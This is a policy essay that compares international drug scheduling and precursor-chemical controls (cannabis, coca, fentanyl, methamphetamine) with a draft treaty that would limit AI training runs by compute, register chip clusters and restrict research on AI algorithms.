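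The greater difficulty is that a drug generally needs evidence of medical use to leave Schedule I, and being in Schedule I makes that evidence harder to collect. The DEA long held that a drug had an accepted medical use only if the FDA had approved it or it passed a five-part test based on scientific evidence and expert opinion. *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design* (Lawrence and Pozen, 2026) describes the agency's view as tied to randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. It quotes the legal scholar Robert Mikos, who calls such evidence "almost impossible to generate" for a drug already in Schedule I. In April 2024 the Justice Department's legal office found the DEA's approach "impermissibly narrow" and endorsed a more flexible test from the health department.

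An AI ban could have the same problem if developers had to show a system was safe before building it but could show that only by building it.

"Almost impossible" is too strong, though. Several prescription drugs derived from cannabis or containing its active ingredients have been moved to lower schedules or removed from the lists. The FDA has issued guidance on evaluating psychedelics, and in April 2026 the President signed an executive order expanding the government's review of them. Researchers in other countries have tested heroin, which is in the strictest schedule of the 1961 treaty, as a treatment for people whom other medicines had not helped. A systematic review cited in *Institutional Design, Drug Policy, and the Limits of Abstraction* (Gillespie and Oliva, 2026) found that supervised heroin treatment can be effective. The treaty therefore allows such trials, and national governments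 decide how hard they are to run.

The American rules seem to favour applicants with money and patience. According to Lawrence and Pozen, the DEA has never granted a rescheduling petition that did not come from a pharmaceutical company. A company that expects to sell a patented medicine can pay for years of trials and legal work, but nobody has the same incentive to do this for a plant that anyone can grow.

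### Cannabis after 2020

In 2020, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs removed cannabis from Schedule IV of the treaty, which lifted the special measures but left the drug under the ordinary controls of Schedule I.

American law did not follow automatically. On 29 August 2023 the health department recommended moving cannabis to Schedule III, the American category for drugs with accepted medical uses and a lower potential for abuse. The Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024, but it then stalled in a dispute over who could take part in the hearing. The DEA had chosen 25 participants, and some supporters of the change accused it of favouring opponents and of having improper private contact with them. A judge cancelled the hearing in January 2025, eight days before it was due to start.

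President Trump ordered officials in December 2025 to finish rescheduling cannabis, and four months later he complained that they were "slow-walking" it, according to FDA Law Blog (2026). That week the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, moved FDA-approved cannabis products and cannabis covered by a state medical licence to Schedule III without a hearing. All other cannabis that federal law defines as marijuana stayed in Schedule I, except for a few products the government had already moved.

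Blanche could act quickly because American law lets the Attorney General skip the usual procedures when scheduling a drug to meet treaty obligations. The legal route for relaxing the controls therefore came from the 1961 Convention, which critics often blame for keeping cannabis illegal. The treaty also requires governments to buy the whole cannabis harvest, so under the order the government will buy it from licensed growers at a nominal price and sell it back to them.

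The order now lets some scientists obtain cannabis from a state-licensed supplier without risking prosecution or their DEA registration for that reason alone. It changes nothing for companies developing cannabis medicines, according to *Federal marijuana rescheduling arrives* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. That fits the order's wording, since a medicine still in development has no FDA approval and usually no state medical licence. In May, two groups opposed to the change asked a federal appeals court to overturn the order (Smart Approaches to Marijuana, *Petition for Review*, 2026).

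The wider proposal went to a new hearing that was scheduled to begin on 29 June. This time the DEA admitted only outside parties understood to oppose rescheduling, according to Law360's *DEA Picks Only Pot Foes To Join Rescheduling Hearings*. The DEA's page for the case, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026), lists transcripts for 11 days of testimony. In September the judge suspended the case after the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported gaps in the scheduling process. He later refused to reopen the hearing but allowed further briefs, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, a group that campaigns for legal cannabis. Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) reported that the parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November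 and were waiting for his recommendation. By then, more than three years had passed since the health department's recommendation.

### The coca leaf review

The WHO answered more quickly on coca leaf, but it had not reviewed the leaf for more than 30 years when one government asked it to. The resulting review, *Feuille de coca* (2025), found low toxicity, little evidence of dependence and some potential therapeutic effects. The WHO's expert committee accepted that chewing the leaf or drinking it as tea does not appear to pose a significant risk to public health, but still recommended keeping coca in Schedule I of the treaty.

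The committee's main reason for keeping coca leaf scheduled was that people can easily and profitably turn it into cocaine. Under the treaty's conversion rule, that is enough to schedule the leaf even if it does little harm itself. The committee also worried about growth in coca farming and the cocaine market. According to WHO (2026), the Commission did not need to vote when it met in March 2026 because the committee had proposed no change.

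Critics say the outcome shows that the system can't correct its own mistakes. WOLA, an American group that works on human rights in Latin America, emphasises that the four academic teams hired for the review did not find the leaf harmful. TNI's *Coca review denouement* disputes the committee's use of the conversion rule and its claim that removing the leaf would weaken controls on cocaine. The critics are right that evidence about chewing and tea could hardly change the result if convertibility was decisive. The committee considered that evidence, but it applied a rule that governments had written to protect the controls on cocaine. Giving the leaf's own safety more weight would require amending the treaty or reading the rule differently.

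At the same March session, the Commission added two synthetic opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid to the lists, less than six months after the WHO's experts had reviewed them. Acting quickly makes sense when new drugs are killing people, but a system that adds substances within months and takes decades to revisit old decisions will tend to accumulate controls.

### Who should control the schedules

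Congress gave the power to schedule drugs to the Attorney General in 1970, and the Attorney General normally delegates it to the DEA, which President Nixon created in 1973 to suppress drug trafficking. Lawrence and Pozen argue that the DEA is the wrong agency to schedule drugs, because an agency that enforces drug laws gains work and money from strict schedules and its staff are trained to see drugs as a crime problem. (Lawrence was a senior adviser at the DEA in 2022 and 2023.) They cite the campaign against pill mills as an example of the harm this can do, since it seems to have pushed some patients towards more dangerous illicit drugs.

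Marks (2025) argues in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* that in 1970 Congress gave scientific questions to health officials and law enforcement questions to the Justice Department. He says law enforcement officials have since taken over decisions that belonged to health officials.

Many critics would give the FDA control of the schedules. Lawrence and Pozen consider this an incomplete improvement. FDA staff often go on to work for drug companies, and the agency did not stop Purdue. They also think many of the questions are political. A pharmacologist can measure how toxic a drug is, but has no special authority to decide how much weight to give to pleasure, religious use or the damage done by prison sentences. Current law gives no weight to benefits outside medicine.

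They would therefore have a politically accountable official, preferably the health secretary, make the decisions personally after hearing from a much wider range of people, including drug users. They would also add two schedules for non-medical use, one to reduce harm and the other to allow sales under tight controls on marketing. These would matter because regulators now often have to choose between criminalising a drug and leaving its users open to commercial exploitation. Pozen and Lawrence (2026) point out in *The right schedule for marijuana among other drugs does not yet exist* that the UN treaties impose similar limits.

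They would still keep a general system of schedules instead of having Congress pass a law for each drug. A single industry can dominate the debate over a law about its own product. In 2018, for example, Congress legalised hemp and accidentally opened a national market in intoxicating drinks and sweets made from it. The new hemp industry then fought for years to keep the loophole, until Congress voted in 2025 to close it.

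In their reply, Gillespie and Oliva agree that a health agency should replace the DEA but have more confidence in the FDA. Its scientists already weigh benefits against harms and use evidence from ordinary medical practice as well as trials. In 2019, case reports of withdrawal and suicide led the agency to require new warnings about stopping opioids too abruptly. Some distance from politics may even help, because there is so much prejudice against people who use drugs.

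Gillespie and Oliva's larger objection is to the criteria for scheduling a drug, which rely heavily on its potential for "abuse," a word the law never defines. The DEA treats diversion from legal channels and use without medical advice as signs of abuse. But once a drug is in Schedule I, nobody outside a study can buy it legally or take it on medical advice, so the restriction produces the evidence that officials use to justify it. Any agency would struggle to apply these criteria, and the two are wary of adding schedules before Congress has rewritten the criteria.

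The GAO report gives some support to this view. It found that the DEA's decision was in line with the health department's position in all 84 cases that reached a final decision, according to Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*. If the agencies nearly always agree, moving the power from one to the other might change few results, whereas new criteria could change many. But the count leaves out undecided cases, and an agency can resist a recommendation by delaying a decision without formally rejecting it. The DEA has been accused of doing this with the current cannabis proposal, which is still undecided.

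The cannabis case is also a partial test of Lawrence and Pozen's proposal. An official who answered directly to the President did in four months what the regular process had failed to do in more than two years, although he rescheduled cannabis only in part. But a later Attorney General could try to reverse the decision just as quickly. Lawrence and Pozen generally welcome such shifts because the system has changed so little, provided that officials consider people who rely on the existing rules. A laboratory planning a ten-year study might still prefer a stricter rule that it could count on.

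## Precursor chemicals and drugs redesigned to escape the schedules

The drug treaties and American law both rely mainly on lists of named substances. Manufacturers can therefore get around a ban by making a listed drug from industrial chemicals that governments can't simply outlaw, or by switching to a drug or an ingredient that nobody has listed yet.

### The 1988 controls on ingredients

In 1988 governments adopted a third drug treaty, the United Nations (1988) Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances. Article 12 sorts precursors into two tables. Table I, the stricter one, includes ephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, and acetic anhydride, which heroin makers need. Table II consists mostly of common solvents and acids. After additions in December 2024, the tables covered 51 chemicals, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment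 Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025).

Any party or the INCB can propose a chemical. The Board then assesses whether illicit manufacturers often use it and whether the resulting drugs do enough harm to justify international action. It must also consider the chemical's lawful uses and how easily both traffickers and lawful users could switch to alternatives. The drafters therefore foresaw substitution, but they left the Board to deal with it one chemical at a time.

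Listing a precursor is harder than listing a narcotic under the 1961 Convention. It takes the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members, or 36 of 53, and the controls don't take full effect until 180 days after the Secretary-General has informed governments. On 19 March 2024 the Commission listed both the opioid butonitazene and two fentanyl precursors. The controls on butonitazene began in June, but those on the precursors began only in December.

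The controls are much lighter than those on narcotics. Article 12 sets no ceiling on supply and doesn't reserve the chemicals for medicine and science. Governments must monitor international trade, require proper labels and records, and seize a listed chemical if there is enough evidence that it is headed for an illicit laboratory. Companies must report suspicious orders, but they need a license only if their government chooses to require one.

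The main safeguard is advance notice. An importing government may ask for notice of every Table I shipment before it leaves, and the exporting government must then supply the names of the firms, the chemical, the quantity, and the expected date and point of entry. This gives the importing government time to check whether the buyer exists and to object. Since 2006 governments have exchanged these notices through an INCB website called PEN Online (for "pre-export notification"). They used it to monitor more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025, according to UN News (2026). The INCB counts about 500,000 notices since the launch and says recipients have viewed 85 per cent of them, leaving about 75,000 unviewed.

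Controls on acetic anhydride, which is used to make heroin, are meant to stop only a tiny share of the trade. In the year to November 2024, exporting governments gave notice of 2,239 shipments, totalling about 0.8 billion litres. By the INCB's estimates, turning Afghanistan's entire 2023 opium harvest into heroin would have taken at most 67,000 litres, less than a hundredth of one per cent of that trade. The Taliban's ban had made the harvest unusually small, but even the 2022 crop, almost 19 times as large, would have needed less than 0.2 per cent. A limit on total trade would therefore be useless, and officials have to find the few orders intended for heroin production.

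They seem to do this fairly well at the border. The INCB reports few attempts to divert acetic anhydride from international trade, and most known diversion now happens inside countries, where Article 12 requires no notices. In August 2024 thieves in the Netherlands took 27,000 litres, more than all governments together reported seizing in 2023, though the authorities later recovered 15,000 litres.

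Article 12 also exempts pharmaceutical preparations, so it does not cover cold tablets that contain ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Traffickers can extract these chemicals from the tablets. The Board now asks governments to control the tablets in the same way as the chemicals.

### Two suppliers closed in 1995

Some of the best evidence on the effects of cutting off a drug ingredient comes from the United States. In mid-1995 the DEA closed two companies that seem to have supplied more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked the market before and after the closures, using federal records of drug prices and purity along with hospital, treatment and arrest records, largely from California.

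The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50 per cent and treatment admissions by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent, and felony arrests for the drug fell by half. A before-and-after study of one event can't rule out coincidence, but the higher price and lower use suggest a shortage, because the price should have fallen if people had lost interest in the drug.

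The shortage was temporary, evidently because producers found other sources. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within 18. Judging the operation by its first three months would therefore have overstated its success. It did spare many people a stay in hospital, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even while the drug was scarce.

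Many small producers made methamphetamine from cold tablets, and American states later began to restrict sales of these medicines, at different times. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) used the differences in timing to compare states with and without the rules. The rules reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent, which was useful because home laboratories catch fire and contaminate houses. But the researchers found no sign that people consumed less methamphetamine, presumably because larger producers, many of them in Mexico, replaced the lost supply.

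Controls on precursor chemicals also burdened ordinary patients. New Zealand used to require a prescription for cold remedies containing pseudoephedrine. In April 2024 it began letting pharmacists sell them without one, provided they record the buyer's name and address.

Large producers have turned to what the INCB calls designer precursors, close relatives of listed chemicals that suppliers make to get round the controls. In 2023 governments seized almost 56 tons of one family of these, which was not yet under international control. The following year the Commission added 16 designer precursors of amphetamine-type drugs to Table I, none of which had a known lawful use. The older ingredients still circulate too, and governments seized more ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2023 than in the previous two years combined.

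### Fentanyl's changing ingredients

Fentanyl is fully synthetic, so its makers need no poppy fields, and it is so potent that a modest amount of precursor supplies a large market. International controls on its precursors began in October 2017 with NPP and ANPP. In March 2022 the Commission decided to add three more, two of which the INCB described as close chemical relatives, and those controls took effect in November. Controls on 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone followed in December 2024, bringing the total to seven, where it remained in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*.

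Seizures suggest that producers were using precursors before they were listed. In 2023 the authorities seized 2.5 tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, which was then unlisted and could have made between 1.2 and 2.8 tons of fentanyl. All of it was passing through the United States on the way to Mexico. By comparison, governments seized a little over 580 kilograms of ANPP, the most frequently seized of the five precursors already on the list. American officials also found 650 kilograms of another unlisted ingredient and 6 kilograms of a chemical designed as a disguised form of 4-piperidone. No government had reported a seizure of that chemical to the INCB before, and 4-piperidone itself was not yet controlled.

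Another weakness is that advance notice only works on exporters who declare what they are shipping. Declared international trade in ANPP came to 2 grams in the year to November 2024, so almost none of the 580 kilograms can have moved through the notification system. The INCB suspects unregistered dealers or a "grey market". Listing a chemical still gives customs officers a reason to seize it.

Seizure data are at best a rough guide, because they depend on where the police look. Only Canada, Mexico and the United States have reported notable seizures of fentanyl precursors. Many governments report nothing. By November 2024, only 115 had filed their precursor returns for 2023, and only 33 had explained how traffickers obtained the chemicals. Governments also alert each other to individual incidents through another INCB platform, and these alerts are consistent with the seizure data. In the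 year to November 2024, they covered 147 substances, only 18 of which were under international control.

The Board has tried to keep up by monitoring chemicals before they are listed. In October 2022 it opened a second website, PEN Online Light, where governments can give voluntary notice of shipments of unlisted chemicals. Fifteen exporting countries do so. China is an active user. It has also blocked suspicious exports of GBL, an industrial chemical that people turn into the sedative GHB, stopping almost 510,000 litres in 2022 and more than 100,000 in 2023.

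Formal listing can also have an effect quickly. In March 2025, three months after the controls on 1-boc-4-piperidone began, governments used PEN Online to stop a shipment of 3 tons, according to the UN Information Service. That was more than the world had seized in all of 2023. The supplier or the buyer may not have adjusted to the controls yet, in which case similar interceptions will become rarer as traffickers adapt.

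### Lists and classes

Drugs change even faster than their ingredients. UNODC collects reports of "new psychoactive substances", drugs of abuse that the 1961 and 1971 treaties do not cover when they appear. Laboratories and governments had reported 1,525 of them by 6 August 2026, including 110 new in the 2025/6 period, according to UNODC (2026). UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 on the world market in 2024, 118 of them for the first time.

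The Commission doesn't need to list every new drug, since many never spread and the average one lasts less than two years in a national market. But that also means a drug may be gone by the time the WHO has reviewed it and the Commission has voted. The drugs that do matter can spread quickly. Protodesnitazene, an opioid first reported in 2025/6, has already turned up in nine countries on five continents.

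The alternative is to ban a whole chemical family at once. China did this for fentanyl-type drugs in 2019, at the request of the United States. In 2016 and 2017, 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American officials seized from shipments into the United States had come from China. According to a 2025 State Department report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, "almost no" fentanyl or related drugs had since come directly from China.

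The class ban worked as intended, and Chinese companies could no longer legally export a new variety of fentanyl just because the schedules didn't name it. But fentanyl kept reaching America. Chinese companies sold precursors instead, and Mexican groups used them to make the drug.

The United States temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2018, and the HALT Fentanyl Act made the ban permanent in July 2025. The Act places a drug in Schedule I if its structure differs from fentanyl's in any of several specified ways, unless the drug is already scheduled separately or approved as a medicine. Prosecutors don't have to show that the drug is dangerous, or even that it has any effect.

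An older American law, the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, tried to avoid that. It treats a drug intended for human consumption as a Schedule I substance if the drug is substantially similar to a listed one in both structure and actual or claimed effects. This spares harmless compounds, but prosecutors have to prove the similarity in court, often with chemists testifying on both sides, and a manufacturer can't be sure in advance whether the law covers a new compound.

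In 2016 Britain banned the supply of almost any substance that people take for its effect on the mind, and had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food. A ban that wide is hard to evade by redesigning a molecule. It also reverses the usual position, because a new substance is illegal until somebody obtains an exemption.

Small changes to a drug's structure can alter its effects completely, which is a problem for any class based on structure. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is a close relative of the painkiller oxymorphone. American regulations put opium and its derivatives in Schedule II as a group and have to exempt naloxone by name. Several relatives of fentanyl, such as remifentanil and sufentanil, are standard anaesthetics. They are outside the class ban because doctors were already using them and regulators had scheduled them separately. A useful relative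 that nobody has tested yet is not exempt, and a chemist who wants to test it must follow the Schedule I rules, although the 2025 law eases some of them for research.

How much harm a class ban does therefore depends on what else is in the class. A ban on designer precursors does almost no harm, since nobody has a lawful use for them. China now controls every ester (a type of chemical variant) of three amphetamine precursors, whereas the international tables name only some, and Canada has extended its control of 4-piperidone to all derivatives and analogues. The INCB encourages other governments to do the same. A ban on a family that includes anaesthetics and possible antidotes does more harm, which is mostly invisible because it consists of medicines that nobody develops.

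Manufacturers can also avoid a class ban by switching to a different chemical family. Nitazenes, for example, aren't covered by any definition based on fentanyl's structure. Together with another group, the orphines, they made up the largest share of the newly reported drugs that UNODC found spreading across several continents in 2025/6. Fentanyl controls may have encouraged this, though traffickers had other reasons to try new opioids. A broader definition doesn't stop manufacturers, but it forces them to make a bigger change, which takes more skill and time than adding one atom to a listed drug.

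### When control of an ingredient lasts

Controlling an ingredient seems to have a lasting effect when few suppliers can provide it and manufacturers cannot easily replace it. The cases so far are consistent with this.

| Case | Few suppliers? | Easy substitute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methaqualone powder, early 1980s | Yes, a few factories abroad | Apparently not | The drug almost disappeared from the American market by 1984 |
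| Methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | Yes, at first | Yes, from other suppliers | A severe shortage that had mostly ended within 18 months |
| Cold tablets in American states | No, thousands of shops | Yes, methamphetamine from larger producers | 36 per cent fewer laboratories, no measured change in use |
| Acetic anhydride | No, a huge industrial trade | To some extent | Little diversion from international trade, but leaks within countries |
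| Fentanyl precursors since 2017 | Fairly few | Yes, unlisted chemicals | Producers changed ingredients |

The 1995 case suggests that the number to count is how many companies could start supplying if the current ones closed, not how many supply now. Two companies dominated the market, but others could replace them within months because the chemicals were in wide lawful use and the business needed no rare skill or equipment. Methaqualone evidently had few potential replacement suppliers, at least among factories whose governments would tolerate the trade.

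Fentanyl is a harder test, because the supply of its precursors does look concentrated. The National Security Data and Policy Institute's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), an American analysis of the trade between January 2020 and September 2025, found a limited number of suppliers. China accounted for the largest share of shipments from companies that the analysts considered high-risk. India shipped less, but a higher proportion of its shipments were chemicals relevant to fentanyl. Pressure on a few dozen exporters might therefore achieve more than another entry in Table I, as pressure on the methaqualone factories did. But the same exporters can sell a different chemical, so the pressure would have to cover everything they sell to buyers in the fentanyl trade, including legal products.

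Overdoses from synthetic drugs have recently fallen by 27 per cent in the United States and 17 per cent in Canada. Scarcer precursors could be one of several reasons. The Board thinks it is too early to say whether the fall will last, and the recovery of the methamphetamine market after 1995 is a good reason for caution.

There are only five cases, and methaqualone is the only clear success. Even in that case, pressure on the factories was only one of several causes. For AI, advanced chips meet the first half of the condition better than any of these chemicals, because very few companies can make them. The most likely substitute for the chips is algorithms that need less computing.

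## A draft treaty that bans large training runs and licenses exceptions

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from November 2025 that aims to control both chips and algorithms. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs, licenses medium-sized ones and leaves small ones alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably be a catastrophe. Their notes on the fifteen articles take most of their precedents from arms control, but the draft has the same basic structure as the 1961 Convention.

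Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can check a proposed training run against that definition, so the article presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, whatever the run was for. Purpose therefore matters less than it does for morphine, and mainly when someone asks for an exception.

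### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) to 10^24 | Advance report, approval on site, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | Ban, unless the run has a carve-out |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

Some companies had already trained models above the ban line. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so the draft does not ban their use. It limits further training to keep anyone from making them much more capable.

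Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces a dangerous model. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, and FLOP is only a proxy for that, since two runs of the same size can produce a narrow medical model and a general one. Drug schedules, by contrast, sort substances by effects that doctors and laboratories have observed.

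MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, gives the same thresholds. It also keeps the approval procedure and the emergency powers.

### How the licence works

A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would supervise the medium-sized runs. Before a run starts, the government concerned must submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The body's staff can examine the data at the training facility, and can refuse the run if they do not see enough of it. They also approve in advance any small changes to the run.

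Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing and be present at the facility. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. It can also test the finished model.

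The closest counterpart in drug control is the pair of permits for an international shipment, which also requires two governments to check the same transaction. But the buyer's and seller's governments usually both want the trade to go ahead. The United States and China, by contrast, are rivals in AI, and either could hold up the other's medical research without giving a reason. The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors. A government could complain to the Executive Council, the coalition's governing body, but at first its only members are the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree.

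Unlike the November draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats a run as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. The agency also keeps the details of declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, whereas the technical body in the November draft shares them with both the United States and China. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, but they can remember what they have read, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information.

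Like Britain's ban on psychoactive substances, the whitelist prohibits by default. Developers may not use a new training method in a licensed run until the technical body has approved it, so they gain nothing by inventing a slight variant of a banned one. However, every harmless improvement also has to wait for approval.

### The carve-outs

Article IV(4) lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and any "other activities" that its head, the Director-General, considers safe. Either the United States or China can veto a carve-out. For a training run above 10^24 FLOP, a carve-out can lift the ban and put the run under the technical body's oversight. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it can create a presumption that the technical body will approve the run.

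If a group of hospitals wanted to train a diagnostic model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 took, the ban would normally stop them. But the Director-General could judge the project safe and let it go ahead unless the United States or China objected. If a car company trained a new driving model every month with 10^23 FLOP, the technical body's approval would be presumed. The presumption covers only that approval, so the company might still need both inspectors' signatures each time.

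The whitelist applies to every run above 10^22 FLOP, so presumably to these runs too. The article sets no maximum size for an exempt run and no expiry date, and it does not specify who may hold a carve-out or what the holder may do with the finished model.

The most serious gap seems to be that the draft has no rules for the finished model. Anyone may do further training of up to 10^22 FLOP without approval, even on a model trained under a carve-out. A company could train a very large model for medicine and then use a small, unreported run to adapt it to something else. International drug accounting has a similar weakness, since it ends once a drug reaches the pharmacy. The technical body could close the gap by attaching conditions to each carve-out, but the article doesn't require it to.

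The draft lets one international official, rather than each government, choose the permitted purposes, which should prevent countries from diverging as they have on cannabis. It also lets either of two governments block any exception. In the companion version, a 15-member council has to approve each exception by a two-thirds majority. That would make exceptions harder to get, but no single country could block one.

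Safety evaluations are on the list, but alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is not. The Director-General would have to allow it as one of the "other activities". The omission is odd because Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of successful results. Scientists who study Schedule I drugs have a similar problem.

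### No estimate of need and no yearly total

Unlike drug control, the draft does not require governments to estimate how much AI training their people need for medicine or science. It also sets no yearly total for training by a country or a company. Article VI comes closest, because it lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would leave room to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. It is meant to stop a country from building up spare capacity and then leaving the treaty.

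The training limits apply to each run separately. The draft measures computing in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. A data centre with 100,000 H100s working at half their maximum speed could finish a run just under 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours, so it could complete more than 1,500 such runs in a year. All of them would be legal if the inspectors approved them.

For the draft's main purpose, a limit on each training run may matter more than a limit on the total. The total matters for heroin because a thousand kilograms can do far more harm than one, but many modest models do not obviously add up to a superintelligence.

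An estimate would still be useful for other reasons. Without one, an inspector looking at a company's fiftieth run described as medical could not compare it with a declared need, and nobody would know how much useful work the inspectors had turned away. But an estimate based on the previous year's use could rise with misuse, as the American oxycodone quota did.

### What sixteen chips can do

The licence depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Article V gives governments 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities they have declared to the technical body. Owners keep their chips, whereas opium farmers must hand over their whole crop. Governments must update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

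Under Article VII, the technical body checks what the chips are doing. It can use resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. If it cannot be sure that a group of chips is doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off. Unlike the INCB, the Executive Council can also order an inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

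Clusters of 16 H100s or fewer can stay outside this system. In FP16, a common number format for AI, 16 H100s can perform at most 1.584 × 10^16 operations a second. Training typically achieves about half of that, so:

training time in seconds = FLOP needed ÷ (0.5 × 1.584 × 10^16)

The cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days and 10^24 in about four years. Using FP8, a less precise number format, doubles the speed and cuts these times to 7.3 days and two years, the figures given in the draft's notes. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore secretly exceed the Monitored Threshold within weeks, but would need years to reach the Strict Threshold.

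A lower threshold would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Better algorithms weaken the limit even if nobody buys more chips. The draft assumes that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP run with one twenty-seventh of the computing, or 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in about 54 days in FP16, or 27 in FP8.

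### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the first stage of building a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running models.

A month after the draft appeared, MIRI's own governance team published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper examined models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the smallest training run that had reached each level on an index of test scores. The computing needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results. Taking other research into account, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold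 over the next year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold and a range from 2 to 50.

| Yearly improvement | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10^24 run, after three years | Years until a matching run takes less than 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 183 days | 6.6 |
| 3-fold (the draft) | 54 days | 4.2 |
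| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 35 hours | 2 |
| 20-fold (MIRI, December 2025) | 4.4 hours | 1.5 |

Developers no longer need permission for a matching run once it takes less than 10^22 FLOP. Reaching that point would take about four years at the rate in the draft, but two years or less at either of the higher rates.

All these estimates are shaky. In MIRI's analysis, the results for individual levels ranged from a twofold improvement to a roughly 30,000-fold one. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader argued that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable, and that newer models may simply be better prepared for the tests. But the same reader's forecast for matching a recent DeepSeek model a year later implied a 13-fold improvement, so the disagreement was more about the method than about the likely rate.

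A ban might also slow the improvement of small models. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and under the ban they would generally have no new larger models to use. They could still use existing ones, so small models might keep catching up for some time.

Some algorithmic improvements also help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that two such changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, a run on sixteen chips would benefit less than one in a large data centre, and progress would slow once training runs stopped growing. But the paper's experiments went no higher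 than 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23.

### Restrictions on research

Limits on chips would not stay effective by themselves, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered chips, the manufacture of AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient ones. The technical body classifies each activity as either banned or controlled, meaning that officials monitor it. Governments must prevent banned research and may not fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal if it does not advance general abilities.

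Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 7.2 times as efficient, which is about two years of ordinary progress at once. Other approaches to AI might need far less computing than present methods. Without limits on research, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink by two-thirds every year to give the same protection. It would fall from 16 H100s to 0.6 in three years, or roughly two to six ordinary computers by MIRI's conversion. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

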